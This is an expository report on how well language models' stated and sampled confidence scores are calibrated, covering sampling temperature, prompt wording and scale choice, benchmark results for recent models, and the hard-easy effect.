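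Stated confidence changes much less, according to the widest of these temperature tests. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters trained to forecast real events. They gave it 296 questions about events whose outcomes were known, along with summaries of news articles. The model answered every question ten times at each of ten temperatures, from 0.2 to 2.0, producing 29,600 answers. Each answer came with a stated probability of being correct, and a second language model judged which answers meant the same thing.

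| Measure | Temperature 0.2 | Temperatures up to about 1.6 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 37% | Stayed within about 1 point of 37% | 33% |
| Average stated confidence | About 50% | Stayed near 50% | About 50% |
| Agreement | 66% | Fell steadily | 30% |
| Different answers per question | 1.86 | Rose | 3.50 |

As temperature rose, the average agreement score more than halved, but accuracy changed little over most of the range. Agreement was 29 points above accuracy at a temperature of 0.2 and about 3 points below it at 2.0. A rule such as "accept any answer with at least 60% agreement" would accept far fewer answers at the highest temperature than at the lowest.

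Accuracy can hold steady while answers become much more varied. Suppose three questions each have three options, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The correct answer is the first option for one question, the second for another and the third for the last. At every temperature, the three chances of a correct answer add up to 1, so the expected accuracy is always one in three. Raising the temperature loses some correct answers on the first question and, on average, gains the same number on the other two. Agreement falls from 87% to 51% as the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2.

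At temperatures above about 1.6, Eternis-Forecaster began to produce malformed text, and at 2.0 the software could extract an answer from only 92% of its outputs. Some of the drop in accuracy at very high temperatures may therefore reflect broken formatting rather than worse forecasts.

Stated confidence was stable across temperatures, but the model was overconfident at all of them, with an ECE between 0.11 and 0.15. At the four temperatures that Sarfati and colleagues plotted separately, about 22% of answers had a stated confidence above 90%, and only about 72% of those were right. The ECE was 0.126 at temperature 0.4, 0.118 at 0.8, 0.122 at 1.2 and 0.107 at 1.6. ECE was lowest at 1.6 but the Brier score was lowest at 1.2, so the sweep gives little reason to prefer a particular temperature for stated confidence.

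Another experiment in the same study suggests why the stated confidence hardly changed. The researchers made a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, answer immediately instead of reasoning first. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without the reasoning. The two rankings of questions by average confidence had a correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. The immediate answer also matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. If the prompt largely determines the stated confidence before the reasoning starts, random variation in the reasoning can do little to change it. This evidence is indirect, since the temperature sweep used the smaller model.

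Raising the temperature can also make individual numbers vary more while their average stays the same. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model writes "70%", "80%" and "90%" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. The average is still 80%, but the model now writes "70%" or "90%" more than half the time. The average can change too. If the model writes "95%" with a probability of 0.8 and "50%" with a probability of 0.2 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 lowers the average from 86% to 80%.

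### A case where stated confidence did depend on temperature

Yang and colleagues found one clear exception when they checked whether their results depended on temperature. They tested three open models at the developer's recommended temperature (0.6 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.7 for Qwen3-8B and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b) and at half and a quarter of that value. Before each model answered a question on trivia, grade-school math or an academic subject, the researchers prompted it to estimate its chance of getting the question right. They then compared this estimate with its success rate over repeated attempts.

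Most results were stable. Average accuracy changed by no more than about 1.2 percentage points, and the methods of estimating confidence mostly kept the same ranking. But for gpt-oss-20b on trivia, the Brier score of stated confidence worsened from 0.120 at a temperature of 1.0 to 0.163 at 0.5 and 0.186 at 0.25. A correction fitted on questions with known answers reduced the error, but the corrected score still worsened slightly, from 0.081 to 0.098.

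Lowering the temperature changes the target that confidence scores are measured against. It pushes a model's success rate on each question toward 0% or 100%, so a moderate estimate ends up further from it. Even a score drawn at random got worse, with its Brier score rising from 0.264 to 0.289. The Brier score for stated confidence rose much more, so the changing target probably explains only part of that increase.

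Success rates on individual questions changed with temperature even though the averages were stable. For gpt-oss-20b on trivia, average accuracy was 65.1% at a temperature of 1.0 and 65.7% at 0.25, but the success rate on a single question typically differed by about 14 percentage points between the two settings. A score used to choose a model for each question therefore has to be tested at the temperature in use.

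### Why the results differ

These studies' headline findings appear to conflict mainly because the studies measure different kinds of score. Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match, so it falls as the answers become more varied. Stated confidence is text the model writes about its answer, and its average can stay the same even as the answers vary more.

The results also depend on the range of temperatures tested. The study of AI judges included 0, where agreement carries no information, so any moderate temperature was bound to do better. The medical study compared only 0.6 and 1.0, and its top-p of 0.9 may have further reduced the effect of that change. In the three-option example, going from 0.6 to 1.0 lowers the first option's probability by 15 percentage points without top-p and by 11 with it. Yang and colleagues tested nothing above 1.0, so their results can't rule out problems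 at higher temperatures.

The effect also depends on how strongly the model favors one answer. If the top logit is 10 points above the next, the runner-up is less than 1% as probable as the top answer even at a temperature of 2. If the gap is only 1 point, the runner-up is 37% as probable at a temperature of 1 and 61% at 2. Temperature therefore has little effect on questions that a model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, which included many of the questions in Yang and colleagues' tests. Forecasting questions leave more room for the model's answers to vary.

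The number of possible answers also limits how low the agreement score can go. With two possible verdicts, the most common one must make up at least 50% of the samples. With an open-ended forecasting question, ten samples could in principle give ten different answers and an agreement score of 10%.

All of this evidence comes from mostly fairly small models with downloadable weights. It supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't give a temperature that is safe to copy to other systems.

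### Which settings users can still change

Many users of commercial models can no longer set the temperature. OpenAI doesn't allow custom temperatures or token probabilities during reasoning, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max" with no way to turn reasoning off, so the restriction applies to every use of that model. The documentation for LiteLLM, a software library that passes requests to different companies' models, warns that older versions of the library send the temperature setting on to GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI then rejects the request.

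Older OpenAI models are less consistent. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 includes a reasoning level of "none", and posts on the company's developer forum suggest that this level often makes the temperature setting available again. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p at "none", but reasoning models generally as accepting neither. Another user, in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature under its default settings and GPT-5.5 does not. A system that sets the temperature could therefore work with one version and fail after a routine upgrade.

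If developers turn reasoning off to get a token score, the model may give a different answer, so the score doesn't describe the answer users would see with reasoning on. Google's newest Gemini models may lack token probabilities too, so developers should test the exact model they plan to use.

Agreement between repeated answers can still be measured when the temperature is fixed, as long as the answers vary, but the user can't adjust how much they vary. Generating the answers can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, so ten responses of 1,000 tokens each cost 50 cents. The batch service, for requests that can wait, halves the price.

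People who run open models themselves have full control over decoding, so they can show users a greedy answer, compute its token score before temperature is applied, and draw separate samples to measure agreement. They should check how often the samples match the greedy answer, because the agreement score describes the most common sampled answer, which may not be the one users see.

### What to fix and report

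A confidence score should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. For decoding, that means:

- **Sampling settings:** the temperature, top-p and top-k for the displayed answer, for any repeated samples and for the request that asks for a stated confidence, if it is separate.
- **Token probabilities:** whether they come from before or after temperature, and the name and version of the software.
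- **Repeated samples:** how many there were, how the software grouped them by meaning, and whether the displayed answer was one of them.
- **Failed outputs:** the share of responses from which the software could not extract an answer or a score, and whether these counted as wrong.
- **Closed models:** the exact model name, the reasoning level, the date of the test and which settings the provider did not allow. The date matters because OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra currently lists only one version name, with no dated versions to choose from.

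Scores, especially agreement scores, need to be retested on questions with known answers after any change to these settings. It also helps to run the original test at temperatures slightly above and below the planned one. If the share of answers that pass the cut-off changes sharply while accuracy stays the same, the cut-off depends on the temperature and should not be reused at another setting.

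## How the wording of the request changes the stated number

The wording of a request can have a large effect on a model's average stated confidence, while sampling temperature has little effect. Whoever writes the request makes ordinary choices about the scale, whether to ask for numbers or words, how to present the answer, and how much the model reasons first. Each choice can change the score even when the question and answer stay the same.

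### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Most requests for a confidence score ask for a number from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang compared this scale with several others on six main models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered about 3,100 questions from three datasets covering academic subjects, grade-school math and common misconceptions. They gave each confidence score as a whole number on a scale labeled "no confidence at all" at the bottom and "absolute certainty" at the top.

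On the 0–100 scale, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Because the values cluster, a small change in a cut-off can have a large effect. Changing a rule for GPT-5.2 from "at least 95" to "above 95" would reject another 42% of all its answers.

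The size of the overconfidence is less certain. GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the grade-school math problems right, while much older models score above 90% on the same set. If the grading marked some correct answers wrong, the models were less overconfident than they appear.

To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-d', a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether the scores run high or low overall. They divided it by d', their measure of performance on the task itself, so a ratio of 1 means the scores capture all the available information and 0 means they capture none. Their formula for d' also uses the confidence scores, so the ratio is more useful for comparing scales than as an absolute grade. These are the averages for the six main models and a seventh, Llama-3-8B:

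| Scale | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale was better than the 0–100 scale for all seven models, though the gain was small for some, such as GPT-5.2 (0.95 versus 0.92). It also lowered expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models spread their scores more on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale, even though the 21 values on the 0–20 scale offer no finer a choice than the multiples of five between 0 and 100. On the academic questions, 94% of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five on the 0–100 scale and 61% on the 0–20 scale, although such numbers make up about a fifth of the options on both. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 88% of the time on the 0–100 scale, and the advantage of the 0–20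 scale was unchanged.

Unusual ranges made the scores worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range. A reply of 90 on that scale converts to (90 − 60) ÷ 40 = 75%, so a model that gives its usual numbers ends up with different scores after conversion. GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69 and its ECE doubled to 0.16. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of each model's replies were clearly outside the range.

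The labels at the ends of the scale also matter. "No confidence" could mean that an answer is certainly wrong or that it is a pure guess, and a pure guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. A calibration test treats a score of 0 as a 0% chance of being right, so it is clearer to ask for the probability that the answer is correct.

### Numbers, words and decisions

Different kinds of request can give nearly unrelated scores. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models about each answer in three ways: for a number from 0 to 100, for a label from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. For the decision, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is better than passing when p is above two-thirds.

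The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and decisions, and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the answers in the same order, and one near 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlations were low partly because the numbers varied so little, with 13,121 of the 15,000 at 90 or higher. But the models also declined to answer 27% of the questions where they had given at least 90, even though answering would earn 0.7 points on average if a 90% score were accurate.

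Smaller wording changes matter less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reworded prompts on four sets of factual questions and rated how stable the stated confidence was, with higher ratings meaning more stable. The average rating was 0.986 for rewordings of the request for an answer and 0.913 for rewordings of the request for confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters gave less stable scores, especially when they had to choose from a list of verbal expressions. The models in Ghosh and colleagues' study had at most 7 billion, so their results may exaggerate the problem for larger models.

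A stated number may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a later step, the models chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". In four models that did not reason first, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. For numerical scores, the median difference in AUROC was 0.20, compared with 0.02 for a calibrated token score. (This leaves out one set of results for Gemma 4 31B, which gave 100 more than 98% of the time.)

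A gap like this could arise if the models withheld every answer below some confidence level. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence the part it shared with the token score. The remainder still predicted whether a model would show its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was correct. Four reasoning models showed the same gap. A high number may therefore be better evidence that a model will stick with its answer than that the answer is right.

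### Whose answer it appears to be

Chat software marks each part of a conversation as coming from the user or from the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether these marks affect confidence. Using multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, they showed six open models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

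Confidence was higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

| Method | Extra confidence in "own" answers, six open models | The same for GPT-5.2 | ECE for "own" answers, open models | ECE for "user" answers, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 8 points | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 18 points | 11 points | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Words | 27 points | 22 points | 0.50 | 0.24 |

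The gap varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The gap also appeared on math problems, questions about misconceptions and questions without listed options, averaging about 8 to 20 points.

Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce the opposite result. The researchers' explanation is that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. However, the two prompts for percentages and words also differed in wording. One used "your answer" and the other "the answer", so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from that word and how much from the position of the answer.

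Pasting in an answer doesn't by itself seem to change a model's stated confidence much. When Kim and Kang put a model's own answer back where the model had originally written it, without naming an author, stated confidence moved by at most 2.2 points in any test.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a remedy that requires one extra call and no training. After the model answers, the software puts both the question and the answer in a new user message and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.

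The remedy leaves a lot of error, as the last column of the table shows, and the test may make it look more useful than it is. The models rated all four options for each question, and only one was correct. A constant score of 25% would have had an ECE of 0, so almost anything that lowered the scores would have improved calibration.

People normally want a score for the one answer the model chose, and Qwen3 30B chose correctly 83% of the time. If its confidence in its chosen answers was 95% and the remedy lowered that by the full 35 points, the new score of 60% would be further from 83% than the old one. The drop may be smaller for chosen answers, but anyone who uses the remedy should check this on questions with known answers.

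### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. Evidence is mixed on how this reasoning affects stated confidence, partly because the studies measure different things.

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence by choosing one of ten labeled ranges, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right less often than GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209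 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Most of these pairs also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 should provide a cleaner test because it can run with reasoning on or off. The paper reports that turning reasoning on cut Qwen3's ECE on trivia from 0.207 to 0.063. But Qwen3's results with reasoning on are identical to those of another model, QwQ, on every measure in the main results, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

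Other experiments in the study offer better support. Calibration got worse when the researchers stripped the reasoning of steps such as considering alternatives and backtracking. It improved when they gave non-reasoning models examples of this kind of thinking. Telling models to reason about their own confidence helped only a little.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to guess how confident the experts were in each, from "low" to "very high". Without reasoning, its guesses were about 6% too high on average. With up to 384 tokens of reasoning, they were 21% too high. The accuracy of its guesses rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7%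 at the maximum of 24,576. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88%.

This test measures whether a model can guess experts' confidence in a claim, not whether it knows when its own answers are right. The results therefore provide little evidence about the usual kind of stated confidence.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) also argues that long reasoning causes overconfidence, because a model commits to an early guess and then builds a case for it. The evidence is weak. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B at several reasoning lengths on only 47 trick questions. The model's ECE fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, yet the paper also reports that average confidence was more than 25 points above accuracy at every length. The two figures can't both be true of the same answers, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between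 average confidence and accuracy.

A third possibility is that reasoning hardly changes the number. Sarfati and colleagues found this when they forced their larger forecasting model to answer at once by inserting an empty reasoning section after the prompt. They drew ten answers per question with and without reasoning, and stated confidence did not shift systematically up or down. The rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main test set, and 0.87 and 0.78 on two other sets of news questions.

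Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. It mostly made the model favor its leading answer more strongly. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

These findings can be consistent with those of Yoon and colleagues, because thinking through alternatives may reveal doubts about a trivia answer but help less with a forecast, which depends mostly on the news articles already in the prompt. The forecasting result also comes from one specialized model. There is decent evidence that reasoning can make stated confidence more reliable on factual and academic questions, but no good evidence that any particular length of reasoning works best.

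### Choices to make when writing the request

These studies support some practical defaults:

- **Scale:** Ask for the probability that the answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 20 (certainly right), and divide by 20. Avoid scales with a high minimum or unusual limits.
- **Format:** Specify a whole number and a fixed layout. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, leaving out the whole-number instruction led to about 8% of replies with decimals or ranges such as "85–90".
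- **Position of the answer:** Compare a score given along with the answer to one from a separate request, with the answer in the user's message and the words "the answer" instead of "your answer". Keep whichever does better on the answers the model actually chooses.
- **Reasoning:** Test the reasoning level that the system will use, and retest if it changes.
- **Decisions:** If the system only needs to answer or pass, try asking for that decision directly and stating the cost of an error. The result may differ from applying a cut-off to a number.
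- **Cut-offs:** Count how often each score appears before setting a cut-off, and state whether a score exactly at the cut-off passes.

A separate request could read: "Here are a question and a proposed answer. How likely is the answer to be correct? Reply only with a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 20 (certainly right)." Dai and Wang tested the 0–20 scale, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the position of the answer, but neither tested the two together. Anyone using this wording should therefore test its scores like any others, then keep the wording fixed. Outside text, such as a web page pasted into the prompt, needs separate checks because someone may have written it to change the score.

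## How well calibrated current models are

The same model can be almost perfectly calibrated on one task and badly overconfident on another. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were AI-generated, its average stated confidence was within one percentage point of its accuracy. On questions about financial documents, its confidence was 16 to 19 points too high, and on open problems in mathematics, a version of the model overestimated its chances by about 51 points. Most recent tests of closed models use stated confidence.

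### Multiple-choice questions

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each. A quarter were spatial puzzles, a quarter were multi-step calculations, and a quarter asked for exact words from well-known books. The rest were about things a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model went through the set three times at a temperature of 1.0 and stated a probability with every answer. One human volunteer did the same test once, with internet access and a minute per question.

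| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, all scored 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave confidence scores near 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. A model that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25 however often it is wrong, so low accuracy alone can't produce a score of 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%.

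Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer nearly tied for the best score, but Gemini was right on 82.7% of questions and the volunteer on 70.5%. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's actual score was better than this by 0.103, and Gemini's by only 0.040. The models' scores therefore look less impressive once accuracy is taken into account, although one person with a search engine is a limited baseline.

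Models were less well calibrated on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions that come with images, and found that all eight were overconfident. Their accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.108 and an average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy. The largest such gap among the eight models was 59.6 points.

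### Spotting AI-generated portraits

The best results for general-purpose models come from a narrower task. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits, one at a time. A third were real photographs, and the rest were AI-generated versions of them. The models first saw four labeled examples, then answered "real" or "AI" for each portrait with a confidence from 0 to 100.

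Most of the 14 models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by as much as 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Five new releases tested about four weeks later, in July, all had confidence within 6 points of their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was 0.1 points too high, Kimi K3's was 0.8 too low and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 too low.

These scores were much less useful for finding errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged about 85% on wrong answers, only 8.5 points lower than on right ones.

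The 0.1-point gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the four examples. When the researchers swapped them for others, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 84.5% in the worst of five tries. If its confidence had stayed the same, the model would have been more than 8 points overconfident.

### Questions about a folder of documents

The newest models in the portrait test did less well as agents that search through files, which is how many people now use models. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) wrote a folder of fictional finance and insurance documents and 41 questions that each took two to five linked look-ups. Six models answered every question three times in a "clean" condition, where the folder held only the documents with the answer, and three times in a "buried" condition, where it held all the documents.

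In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence score of at least 90%. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of its answers were correct. In the buried condition, its average confidence was 97.7%, and 78.9% of its answers were correct.

Claude Fable 5's average confidence was closer to its accuracy, at 91.8% against 89.4% in the clean condition and 88.2% against 80.5% in the buried one, leaving out four answers without a usable score. It was also less accurate when it was less confident. In the clean condition, it was right on 95% of the answers it scored at 90 or above and 65% of those it scored in the 80s. It was still overconfident by about 21 points on the answers in the 80s, though there were only 20 of them.

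Grading errors may exaggerate the overconfidence. The grading program rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A more lenient matching rule changed 46 of about 1,470 grades, all from wrong to right. If those changes were spread evenly across the models, each model's accuracy would rise by about 3 points, far too little to close GPT-5.6 Sol's gap. The small number of questions doesn't explain the gap either. Even if three attempts at a question counted as one, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 82.9% would run from about 69% to 91%.

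### Predicting success before starting

An agent may also have to estimate its chance of success before it attempts a task. These estimates test what Yang and colleagues call capability calibration.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, choosing only those it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. The model gave each a probability in August 2026 and worked on them until September 1. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, with proofs checked by computer.

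| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0% |

On average, the model stated a 61.7% chance of solving a conjecture, but it solved 10.3% of them. If its stated chances had been accurate, it would have solved about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

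The scores were better at ranking the conjectures than at estimating each one's chance of success. AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures rated at 75% or higher included 4 of the 9 successes. A mathematician could therefore use the scores to choose where to start. With only nine successes, though, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for AUROC at roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and some of the solved problems shared a proof strategy.

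The model's choice of problems probably widened the gap. A perfectly calibrated model could choose problems by its own ratings without creating a gap, because it would still solve 60% of the problems it rated at 60%. But if the ratings contain random errors, a list limited to high ratings tends to include more overestimates than underestimates. The 51-point gap may therefore not apply to problems that someone else picks.

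Overconfidence was milder on ordinary computer work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three open models predict their success on tasks such as configuring a server or repairing code, then had them try each task 32 times. On an easier set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and two models with about 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the three were overconfident by 15, 24 and 41 points. All three models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

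### Models released since September 2026

Most calibration results for newer models come from tests of specialized "decision models", which make quick choices such as sorting customer requests by topic. The developers of these models run the tests themselves and design the models to give calibrated probabilities, so the results are weak evidence of how well calibrated chatbots are.

*GLiDE* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.020 for its model, with an average confidence of 82.6% and an accuracy of 81.5%. The nine other top models on the same public ranking were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. GLiDE's ECE ranged from 0.018 on language tasks to 0.075 on knowledge tasks.

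*Beveridge* (2026) reports ECEs between 0.011 and 0.034 on most tests of its models. One model did worse on customer-support requests, a subject outside its training. It gave 98.8% of its answers a score of at least 80%, and 88.3% of all its answers were right. The general language models used for comparison gave the same top score to between 23% and 67% of their answers, so a cut-off can only accept or reject all of those answers together. For gpt-oss 120B, no cut-off made the accepted answers 95% accurate.

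Flagship models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appear to have no comparable public test yet. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, but it measured whether they answer simple questions correctly every time, not how confident they are. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and on average they got all 16 attempts right (four at each variant) in 85.8% of groups. If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would do this in only 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). The errors therefore cluster on particular questions, which a good confidence score could identify.

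### The hard-easy effect

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this "hard-easy effect" in people since the 1970s.

The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's confidence always equals 40% plus half its accuracy. The two match when accuracy is 80%. On harder questions, where its accuracy is 60%, its confidence is 70%, or 10 points too high. On easier ones, where its accuracy is 96%, its confidence is 88%, or 8 points too low.

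In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with their accuracy on six sets of questions. The study was preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to their analysis before collecting the data. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and answered 79% of the questions correctly. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

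Comparing different subjects can't isolate the effect of difficulty, so the researchers also built a test called LifeEval. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the real probability for any guess, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question.

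When the margin widened from one year to 20, the models' average stated confidence rose by only 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the real probability rose by 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

Overconfidence grew with difficulty much more slowly in the five reasoning models. Michael and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where 0 means that confidence fully tracks difficulty and 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the other six averaged 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at almost exactly 1. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the other group included several smaller or older models. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), an earlier study of models such as GPT-4o, also found that models respond less to difficulty than people do.

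### How much difficulty explains

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 took both the document test and the portrait test, which makes it possible to look for the effect in newer systems. Sánchez also gave them an easy quiz of 34 questions about charts, in three variants each. The table puts the results together:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol: stated | Right | Gap | Claude Fable 5: stated | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
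| Chart quiz | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |
| Portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% | +0.1 | 82.9% | 88.6% | −5.7 |
| Documents, clean | 98.5% | 82.9% | +15.6 | 91.8% | 89.4% | +2.3 |
| Documents, buried | 97.7% | 78.9% | +18.8 | 88.2% | 80.5% | +7.7 |

Difficulty explains most of the change within each model from the quiz to the documents. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence stayed at about 98% in all three conditions while its accuracy dropped by 18 points. Fable 5's confidence also stayed steady, near 90%, so it was well calibrated on the clean documents partly because it happened to answer about 90% of those questions correctly. On a much harder set, it might look as overconfident as GPT-5.6 Sol does here.

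Differences in overconfidence partly reflect differences in accuracy, because average confidence can't exceed 100%. A model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most 3 percentage points, while one that solves 10% of its problems can be overconfident by up to 90.

Difficulty doesn't explain why the two models differ. They had the same accuracy on the chart quiz, but GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was 8.6 points higher. On the clean documents, its gap between confidence and accuracy was about 13 points larger than Fable 5's. Roughly half of that difference comes from its lower accuracy and half from its higher stated confidence. LifeEval shows a larger difference in confidence between two older models. Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 guessed about equally well, with average chances of success of 53% and 54%, but Haiku 3 stated 80% confidence and Sonnet 4 stated 50%.

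Calibration also depends on the kind of task. Fable 5 had almost the same accuracy on the portraits and the clean documents, but it was underconfident on the portraits and slightly overconfident on the documents. A plausible reason is that difficulty is easier to recognize in some tasks than in others. A one-year margin in LifeEval is obviously harder than a 20-year margin, but an agent that has missed a crucial document may have no sign that it did.

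### Why training produces overconfidence

Language models start out fairly well calibrated in one respect. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, gives good probabilities for the lettered options of a multiple-choice question. Its training rewards this. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. If one continuation is right 70% of the time and another 30%, and the model gives the first a probability q, the average penalty is:

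−0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. At q = 0.95 it rises to 0.93, so the training punishes overconfidence.

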